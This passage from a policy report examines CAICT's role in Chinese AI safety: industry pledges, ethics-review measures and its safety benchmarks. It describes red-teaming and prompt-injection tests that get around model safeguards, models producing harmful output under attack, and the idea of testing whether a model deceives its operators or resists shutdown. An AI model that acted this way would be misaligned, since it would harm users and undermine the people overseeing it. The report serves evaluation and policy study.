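The state also has limited power to direct companies through AIIA. Among the 158 members that specialised in AI, the largest group sold business services such as marketing and consulting, which were not product priorities in the government's three-year plan. AIIA seems better suited to spreading government priorities and rewarding companies that pursue them than to running its members' businesses.

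The ministry's influence was still visible at AIIA's meeting in February 2026. Wang Jiangping, a former MIIT vice-minister, chaired AIIA's strategic committee, and Gan Xiaobin, a serving MIIT official, listed stronger industry self-regulation among the ministry's priorities. A voluntary pledge from AIIA is therefore also an implicit sign of what the regulator wants.

### The AI Safety Commitments

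CAICT drafted the AI Safety Commitments and published them through AIIA in December 2024. The first 17 signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, and the total had reached 22 by January 2026. The text, China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), contains six promises:

1. Set up a safety team with a designated leader, define "realistic safety risk baselines" and manage risks throughout development and deployment. This includes taking suitable precautions with open-source models.
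2. Test models before each release or update, including by having experts attack them ("red-teaming").
3. Protect training data from tampering, and protect users' data and business secrets.
4. Monitor the hardware and software that run AI systems, test them for weaknesses and prepare for incidents.
5. Disclose safety measures, and tell the public about a model's abilities, limits and risks.
6. Study the risks of new applications such as AI agents and robots, and publish the findings.

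The first promise deals with much the same subject as the planned risk management standard. But a company can keep that promise with almost any team and procedure, while a standard can specify what the team must do and what records it must keep.

The pledges resemble the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign those at the time. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found identical wording in places and concluded that the Seoul text had directly inspired CAICT's. The main differences are these:

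| | Seoul commitments | AI Safety Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Companies define intolerable levels of severe risk and promise not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep it below them | Companies set their own "baselines", with no promise to stop |
| Publication | A safety framework, due by the Paris summit of February 2025 | Safety measures and model risks, with no deadline |
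| Enforcement | No penalties | No penalties; "oversight of all stakeholders" |

The most important difference from the Seoul commitments is that the Chinese pledge has no promise to stop. A company could find a severe risk, report it and release the model anyway without clearly breaking the pledge. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive when the government wanted to show support for AI. The Chinese pledge goes further than the Seoul commitments on data, infrastructure and open-source models, though.

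CAICT's summary of the Seoul commitments in its January 2026 report mentions tests before release but leaves out the thresholds. The same report also advises developers to define how much frontier risk they will accept, citing OpenAI's rule that only models of medium risk or below can be deployed. So CAICT recommends something like the Seoul thresholds but hasn't made thresholds part of the pledge.

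At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, CAICT led a second text, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). CnAISDA is a network of Chinese institutions, including CAICT and Tsinghua University, that represents China in international AI safety discussions. The framework added a seventh promise, on international cooperation, and a passage on preventing the misuse of AI in high-risk situations.

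In the 2024 version, companies promised to study "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots. The 2025 revision removed that phrase, and its passage on frontier risks is about people misusing AI. The revised text is stronger on misuse but weaker on loss of control.

### What the pledges have changed

In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed their practices under the six commitments, and CAICT published 43 "typical" examples on a website. The examples cover topics such as safety team structure, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures.

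That is an average of about 2.4 examples per company for six promises. Unless many examples each cover several promises, the average company disclosed something on fewer than half of the six. The word "typical" may mean that CAICT selected the examples from a larger set, in which case readers see only the practices that CAICT or the companies chose to show. Either way, the disclosures are evidence that companies have procedures, but they provide little information about how well the procedures work.

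CAICT seems to recognise this problem. In its January 2026 report, it proposes practical tests, including trials in controlled settings and work with third parties, to check that disclosures are true and the measures work. It had already promised testing as a follow-up to the July 2025 framework. Until such tests are routine, outsiders have to take most of the companies' statements on trust.

The best argument for taking the pledges seriously is that earlier ones came before regulation. According to Singer, AIIA working groups under CAICT officials made recommendations and drafted an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, which became the foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. This is plausible, since a pledge gives regulators a text that large companies have already accepted. But CAC led the work on both sets of rules, and the order of events alone is not enough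 to establish how much CAC took from AIIA.

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) is more sceptical. It says that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, although compliance was patchy elsewhere too, and that the July 2025 framework expanded CAICT's pledges only slightly. It also treats DeepSeek's absence from the second round as a bad sign, but this point is weak because the framework was issued in the name of CnAISDA's members and its published text does not list signatory companies.

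The pledges may also have changed little because Chinese law already required companies to protect personal data and providers of public generative AI services to assess the safety of those services. A signatory could therefore meet parts of the pledge by continuing to obey the law. The promises on red-teaming, public disclosure and frontier research add more to what the law required, but they also leave companies the most discretion.

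The pledges probably matter more as preparation for standards than as a restraint on companies today. The risk management standard will be a good test. If MIIT issues it with specific duties and assessors start checking them, outsiders will be able to verify the first promise. The current text contains no threshold at which a company must stop, so rules based on it would probably concern teams, tests and disclosure.

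### The planned ethics-review centre

Ethics review gives CAICT a route into work that companies are legally required to do. In August 2025 MIIT and other departments published draft rules on AI ethics for public comment. The draft would require companies, universities and other organisations developing AI to set up an ethics review committee or outsource the work, according to CSET's introduction to the *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*.

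Ten departments, including MIIT, adopted the final trial version of the AI ethics review measures on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* (2026). The measures took effect on 2 April. Their final title replaced "management" with "review". *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, by the lawyers Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes the measures as turning abstract principles into procedural requirements that officials can check.

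Reviewers consider six aspects of a project, including human well-being, fairness, privacy, and whether the system is controllable and trustworthy. They also look at practical questions such as the algorithm's design, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (2026). Several of these aspects match the principles in CAICT's 2021 white paper, but this does not show that CAICT supplied them, because they were also common in international frameworks.

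The Ministry of Science and Technology coordinates the overall system, while MIIT and other departments implement and supervise the AI rules, as SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026) explains. The organisations themselves do much of the work. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) traces this approach to general rules from 2023, which made institutions primarily responsible for reviewing their own research.

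In May 2026 MIIT launched a pilot programme for ethics reviews and related services in provinces that have national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Smaller companies without their own specialists are the obvious customers for these services.

CAICT's Technology Ethics Research Center planned to speed up work in the second half of 2026 on a service centre that would conduct AI ethics reviews and advise companies, according to MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026). Bi Chunli, the research centre's deputy head, presented the plan. Bi had also co-written a 2026 survey of Chinese datasets for testing the ethics of language models, so the new centre may test models as well as review paperwork.

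The service centre could make reviews more consistent, but CAICT would have a conflict of interest if it advised a company on a project and then reviewed the same project. Separate staff and published review criteria would reduce the problem. In August 2026 the centre was still in preparation, and CAICT does not appear to have announced its opening since.

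## How CAICT tests AI models for safety

CAICT has tested AI products for other organisations since 2018, at first mainly for quality, such as how well a program translates. In April 2024 it launched the AI Safety Benchmark with AIIA, the industry alliance it runs. The benchmark tests for harmful answers, weak defences against attack, invented facts, and unsafe behaviour in models that write code. According to CAICT's January 2026 governance report, the test set had grown from about 400,000 questions in 2024 to more than a million items by that month.

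### From registration to certificate

An assessment starts with a public call for models. Jeffrey Ding reported in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* that CAICT invited Chinese companies to register for the 2026 round, scheduled the tests for June and July, and promised to issue certificates and publish results afterwards. Registering for a CAICT assessment takes little effort. For a 2026 assessment of AI customer service platforms, which was not a safety test, CAICT asked companies to scan a QR code and fill in a form by 30 June.

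CAICT then gives each model questions from the test set and grades the answers. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a late-2024 study of Chinese bodies that do similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes, describes the two scores CAICT used in the first round:

- **Responsibility score:** the share of questions that the model answers accurately and appropriately.
- **Safety score:** the same share, plus the share of questions that the model refuses to answer.

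If a model answers 60 of 100 questions well, refuses 30 and answers 10 badly, it scores 60 for responsibility and 90 for safety. A model that refused every question would score 0 for responsibility and 100 for safety, so the safety score means little without the responsibility score.

Experts told the study's researchers that companies take part largely for commercial reasons, since a good score helps them sell to customers.

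A CAICT certificate is not a licence to launch a product, and it does not replace the safety assessment required for registration with CAC. The relevant TC260 standard mainly targets content that the Communist Party finds objectionable, from pornography to criticism of its rule, according to CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024). In its introduction to the final text, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, CSET doubted whether regulators could enforce the stricter measures in such a competitive industry.

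The voluntary tests partly overlap with the registration requirements. One of the benchmark's three headings in 2024, first called "content security" and later "bottom lines and red lines", includes politically sensitive and illegal content. CAICT presents the benchmark as an aid to compliance, so a company can use it to prepare for registration. But the voluntary tests are much smaller in scale. CAICT's late-2024 round covered 16 models, while CAC's algorithm registry, a related filing system, listed 3,739 generative AI tools in mid-2025, according to an analysis by Kendra Schaefer cited in ChinAI's *Abandoned?*.

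### Results by round

CAICT has discussed its results in two reports with similar titles. Ding translated the first, an AI safety research report from November 2025. The second is the January 2026 governance report. The table draws on both reports and on earlier announcements.

| Round | Models | Subject | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 8 | 7,343 questions in 12 categories | Two scores per model, without names |
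| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 9 multimodal, 7 language | Resistance to attacks | Scores without company names |
| First quarter of 2025 | Probably 15 | Hallucination | Every model above 10 percent |
| July 2025 | 15 | Safety of coding models | 1 controllable risk, 3 low, 9 medium, 2 high |
| June and July 2026 | Unclear | Five product categories | Unclear |

CAICT also published results for the second quarter of 2024, and recruited models for a third-quarter round that August.

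CAICT's April 2024 safety test covered eight models, including Alibaba's Qwen1.5, Zhipu's ChatGLM3 and Meta's Llama 2. The questions covered subjects such as privacy, bias, violent content, dangerous chemicals and "anti-human tendencies". The wider framework also had an item that Ding translated as "appeal for power", which would make it a test for power-seeking.

That translation is doubtful. CAICT wrote 权利诉求, "appeals for rights". It may have meant "power", since the Chinese words for "rights" and "power" sound the same and CAICT's graphic contained other typing errors. But at least two Chinese legal sources use the same phrase for AI systems asking humans for rights, so *Chinese AISI Counterparts* prefers "rights". The item is also missing from the study's list of the 12 categories in the first round. The evidence that CAICT tested for power-seeking in April 2024 is therefore weak, though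 CAICT did test for hostility to humanity.

In its fourth-quarter 2024 round of tests, CAICT tried to get around the models' safeguards using methods such as prompt injection, which slips unauthorised instructions into the text a model reads. The multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, included one from DeepSeek.

In the November 2025 report, CAICT wrote that a Chinese reasoning model released that year had shown a 200 percent rise in harmful output under attack, meaning the rate tripled. CAICT did not name the model. The figure is hard to interpret without a starting rate, because a rise from 1 to 3 percent is much less alarming than one from 20 to 60 percent.

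The same report's result for DeepSeek's R1 is more useful because it names the model. In a joint test with Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, CAICT found that 6 percent of R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, so a filter that checks only the final answer could miss this material.

CAICT's first-quarter results, published on 8 May 2025, covered only hallucination, in which a model presents false or unsupported statements as fact. In the January 2026 report, CAICT put the hallucination rate at more than 10 percent for language models and more than 30 percent for multimodal models. All 15 models in a chart from the slide version exceeded 10 percent, but their rates varied widely, as ChinAI noted.

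CAICT distinguishes between answers that contradict the facts and answers that contradict what the user wrote. Testers can check the first kind against reference sources and the second against the conversation. The error rate for each kind depends heavily on how hard the test questions are, so a rate above 10 percent does not mean that one in ten everyday answers is wrong.

The July 2025 coding round covered nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. CAICT's coding test set has more than 15,000 items in nine programming languages. The testers took code from real open-source projects, built risky examples from it, and used 13 kinds of attack to turn them into malicious instructions.

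Eleven of the 15 models were rated medium or high risk. Only four did better, so at least five of the nine Qwen models must have been rated medium or high risk. The totals give much less information about the other two companies. For example, the four models that did better could include all of Zhipu's four models or none of them.

**Version 2.0 and the 2026 round.** During 2025 CAICT reorganised the benchmark under five headings: content, protection, applications, scenarios and frontier risks. The five categories in the 2026 call were different. Ding picked out one test from each:

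- **Internal safety:** the safety of coding models.
- **Platforms:** the trustworthiness of platforms for developing large models.
- **Applications:** the safety of AI smartphones.
- **AI used for security:** automated safety tests involving AI agents.
- **Infrastructure:** an "AI coding autonomy rate" assessment.

This list looks more like a catalogue of products for certification than a list of dangers. It has no separate category for frontier risks, although CAICT could have included some under another heading. It is not clear whether CAICT has published the results of the June and July tests.

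### Chinese SafetyQA

CAICT has been much more open about *Chinese SafetyQA*, a benchmark it built with Alibaba and a researcher at Nanjing University. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) published both the method and the data. The benchmark tests what models know about safety, including Chinese law, ethics, discrimination, health and cybersecurity, rather than whether they refuse harmful requests.

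The public benchmark has 2,000 questions, each in a short-answer and a multiple-choice version. They fall into seven main topics, 27 subtopics and 103 finer subtopics. The team used language models to draft questions and answers from source material, checked them with other models and a search engine, removed easy questions, and had people verify the rest. Each question needed a single objective answer that would not change over time. The team left out political and ideological questions to avoid controversy, although these topics matter a great deal in state registration.

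OpenAI's GPT-4o marked the short answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and people checked its consistency. The main score combines two percentages:

score = 2 × C × A / (C + A)

C is the percentage of all questions that the model got right, and A is the percentage it got right among those it attempted. The formula penalises a model that answers only a few easy questions. Nearly all the models attempted almost every question, so the score is close to the plain percentage of correct answers.

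Only three of the 38 models scored above 60, which the team treated as a pass: OpenAI's o1-preview (73.1), Alibaba's Qwen-Max (63.5) and ByteDance's Doubao-pro-32k (63.1). GPT-4o scored 59.4. The low pass rate partly reflects the design of the test, since the team had removed easy questions. The models date from 2024, so the ranking doesn't show how current products compare.

The differences between topics are more informative. Qwen-Max and Doubao scored about 63 on law and regulation, while GPT-4o scored about 53. GPT-4o scored 62 on technical security knowledge, and the two Chinese models scored about 56. Tan and colleagues suggest that Chinese developers have trained their models specifically on Chinese law. The scores for insults and hate are less reliable because that topic has only about 32 questions, so one answer changes the score by roughly three points.

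The team also tried two ways of improving the answers. Letting models look up information helped, especially with small models. Asking them to reconsider raised scores by less than five points and often turned right answers into wrong ones.

A model could correctly identify an act as illegal and still help someone do it. Tan and colleagues checked for this in seven models and found that those with higher scores usually responded more safely to risky prompts, though seven models are too few to be conclusive.

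Alibaba helped write a test on which its own model came second. The questions are public, so outsiders can rerun the test and look for bias, but developers can also train on them, which makes high scores by later models less convincing.

### What buyers and researchers can do with the scores

CAICT deserves credit for updating its safety benchmark regularly, because a benchmark quickly loses value if nobody adds new models and attacks. In mid-2025 Ding checked three Chinese safety benchmarks and called CAICT's "the clear standout in terms of regular updates". SuperCLUE-Safety had last added models in January 2024, and Flames, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, had not changed since December 2023.

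Ding also thought that the scope of CAICT's testing was shrinking, because the early 2025 round covered only hallucination. He later wrote that he had been wrong and had missed the coding tests. Those tests did widen the scope, but part of his concern remains because neither 2025 round covered hostility to humanity, which had been part of the first round.

CAICT now has more competition. *LiveSecBench* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a Chinese benchmark designed for continuous updating. In mid-2026 another institute under MIIT, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, began recruiting companies to build a benchmark covering 31 risks. It argued that current frameworks did not meet the needs of safety governance, according to the South China Morning Post's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. The institute has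 an obvious reason to say so because it is launching a rival product, but it is notable that part of the same ministry considers the existing tests inadequate.

Leaving models unnamed limits the usefulness of CAICT's results more than anything else. If CAICT publishes scores without names, a hospital choosing between two chatbots cannot use the scores to compare them. It has to rely on what the vendors disclose, and a vendor can withhold a bad score. Researchers also cannot repeat a test on the same model or check whether a company fixed a weakness before the next round.

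There are reasons for withholding names. Companies may be more willing to submit a model if a poor result will not embarrass them, and detailed results could help attackers. The trial Chinese version of *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, from the international industry group MLCommons, also has anonymous scores because the benchmark is still in development. That reason is weaker for CAICT, which was still withholding names after several rounds. Testers can also name Chinese models without serious consequences. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) names models from Alibaba and ByteDance alongside American ones.

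Certification may add a conflict of interest. CAICT sells commissioned tests, but it is unclear whether companies pay for the safety assessments. If they do, CAICT has a reason to please them. Even if the assessments are free, CAICT depends on companies to volunteer, and it runs the alliance that many of them belong to.

CAICT rated most of the models in its July 2025 results as medium or high risk, which is evidence against an obvious bias. But Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu all release models that anyone can download, so CAICT may not have needed their cooperation for that round. A better safeguard would be to publish every certified product's full scores, along with the pass mark and the number of applicants that failed.

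### Loss of control and weapons

CAICT's tests cover the most extreme risks only lightly. The April 2024 questions on "anti-human tendencies" measured what a model wrote, but a model can write something hostile without being able to act on it, and a dangerous model could give polite answers. To learn about loss of control, testers would also need to give a model tools and a task, then watch whether it deceives its operators or resists shutdown.

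Coverage of weapons is similarly limited. The first round included dangerous chemicals, and the coding tests are relevant to cyberattacks. But a model that refuses a harmful question may still be capable of answering it, and an attacker may be able to get past the refusal. None of the published results described here measures how much a model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

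CAICT's own description of the field supports this reading. The January 2026 report lists the AI Safety Benchmark under "content safety" and puts tests of dangerous capability thresholds in a separate group, with the American evaluator METR and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of American AI companies, as examples. The "frontier" heading in version 2.0 could cover such tests, but the heading alone is not evidence that a working test exists.

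Chinese officials may come to want such tests. TC260's September 2025 risk framework reflects growing concern about loss of control and the misuse of open-source models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

### CAICT as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in late 2023, now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, respectively. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* listed CAICT among the most promising Chinese partners for these institutes and recommended evaluations as the topic for discussion.

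CAICT has a good claim to the role because it combines technical testing, standards work and international contacts, and has direct access to both MIIT and the companies. By March 2024 it had evaluated more than 60 models from over 30 organisations, including Huawei and Baidu, though not only for safety. Its interest in extreme risks also predates the benchmark. In a November 2023 paper, CAICT discussed humans losing control of AI and proposed that countries jointly explore testing methods while respecting each other's "political security".

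CAICT's tests are voluntary, but this is not a serious objection to them. The United States also completed a voluntary evaluation framework for advanced models in August 2026, according to the Chinese industry digest 网信产业动态周报. The same issue reported that the White House would not require American safety tests for Chinese open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves. That makes credible testing in China more valuable to people elsewhere who use those models.

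The stronger objections are that CAICT has published little on dangerous capabilities, tests partly for political content, and promotes the industry whose products it certifies. Foreign institutes would also struggle to use results that don't identify the models. By contrast, the British institute has released Inspect, software that other testers can use to run their own evaluations.

CAICT therefore makes most sense as a partner for testing hallucination, resistance to attacks and the safety of coding models. In these areas, testers in different countries could run the same questions on the same named models and compare results. For weapons-related misuse, the Shanghai AI Laboratory looks like a better first partner, because its public benchmark, SALAD-Bench, already has questions on whether a model would help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons.
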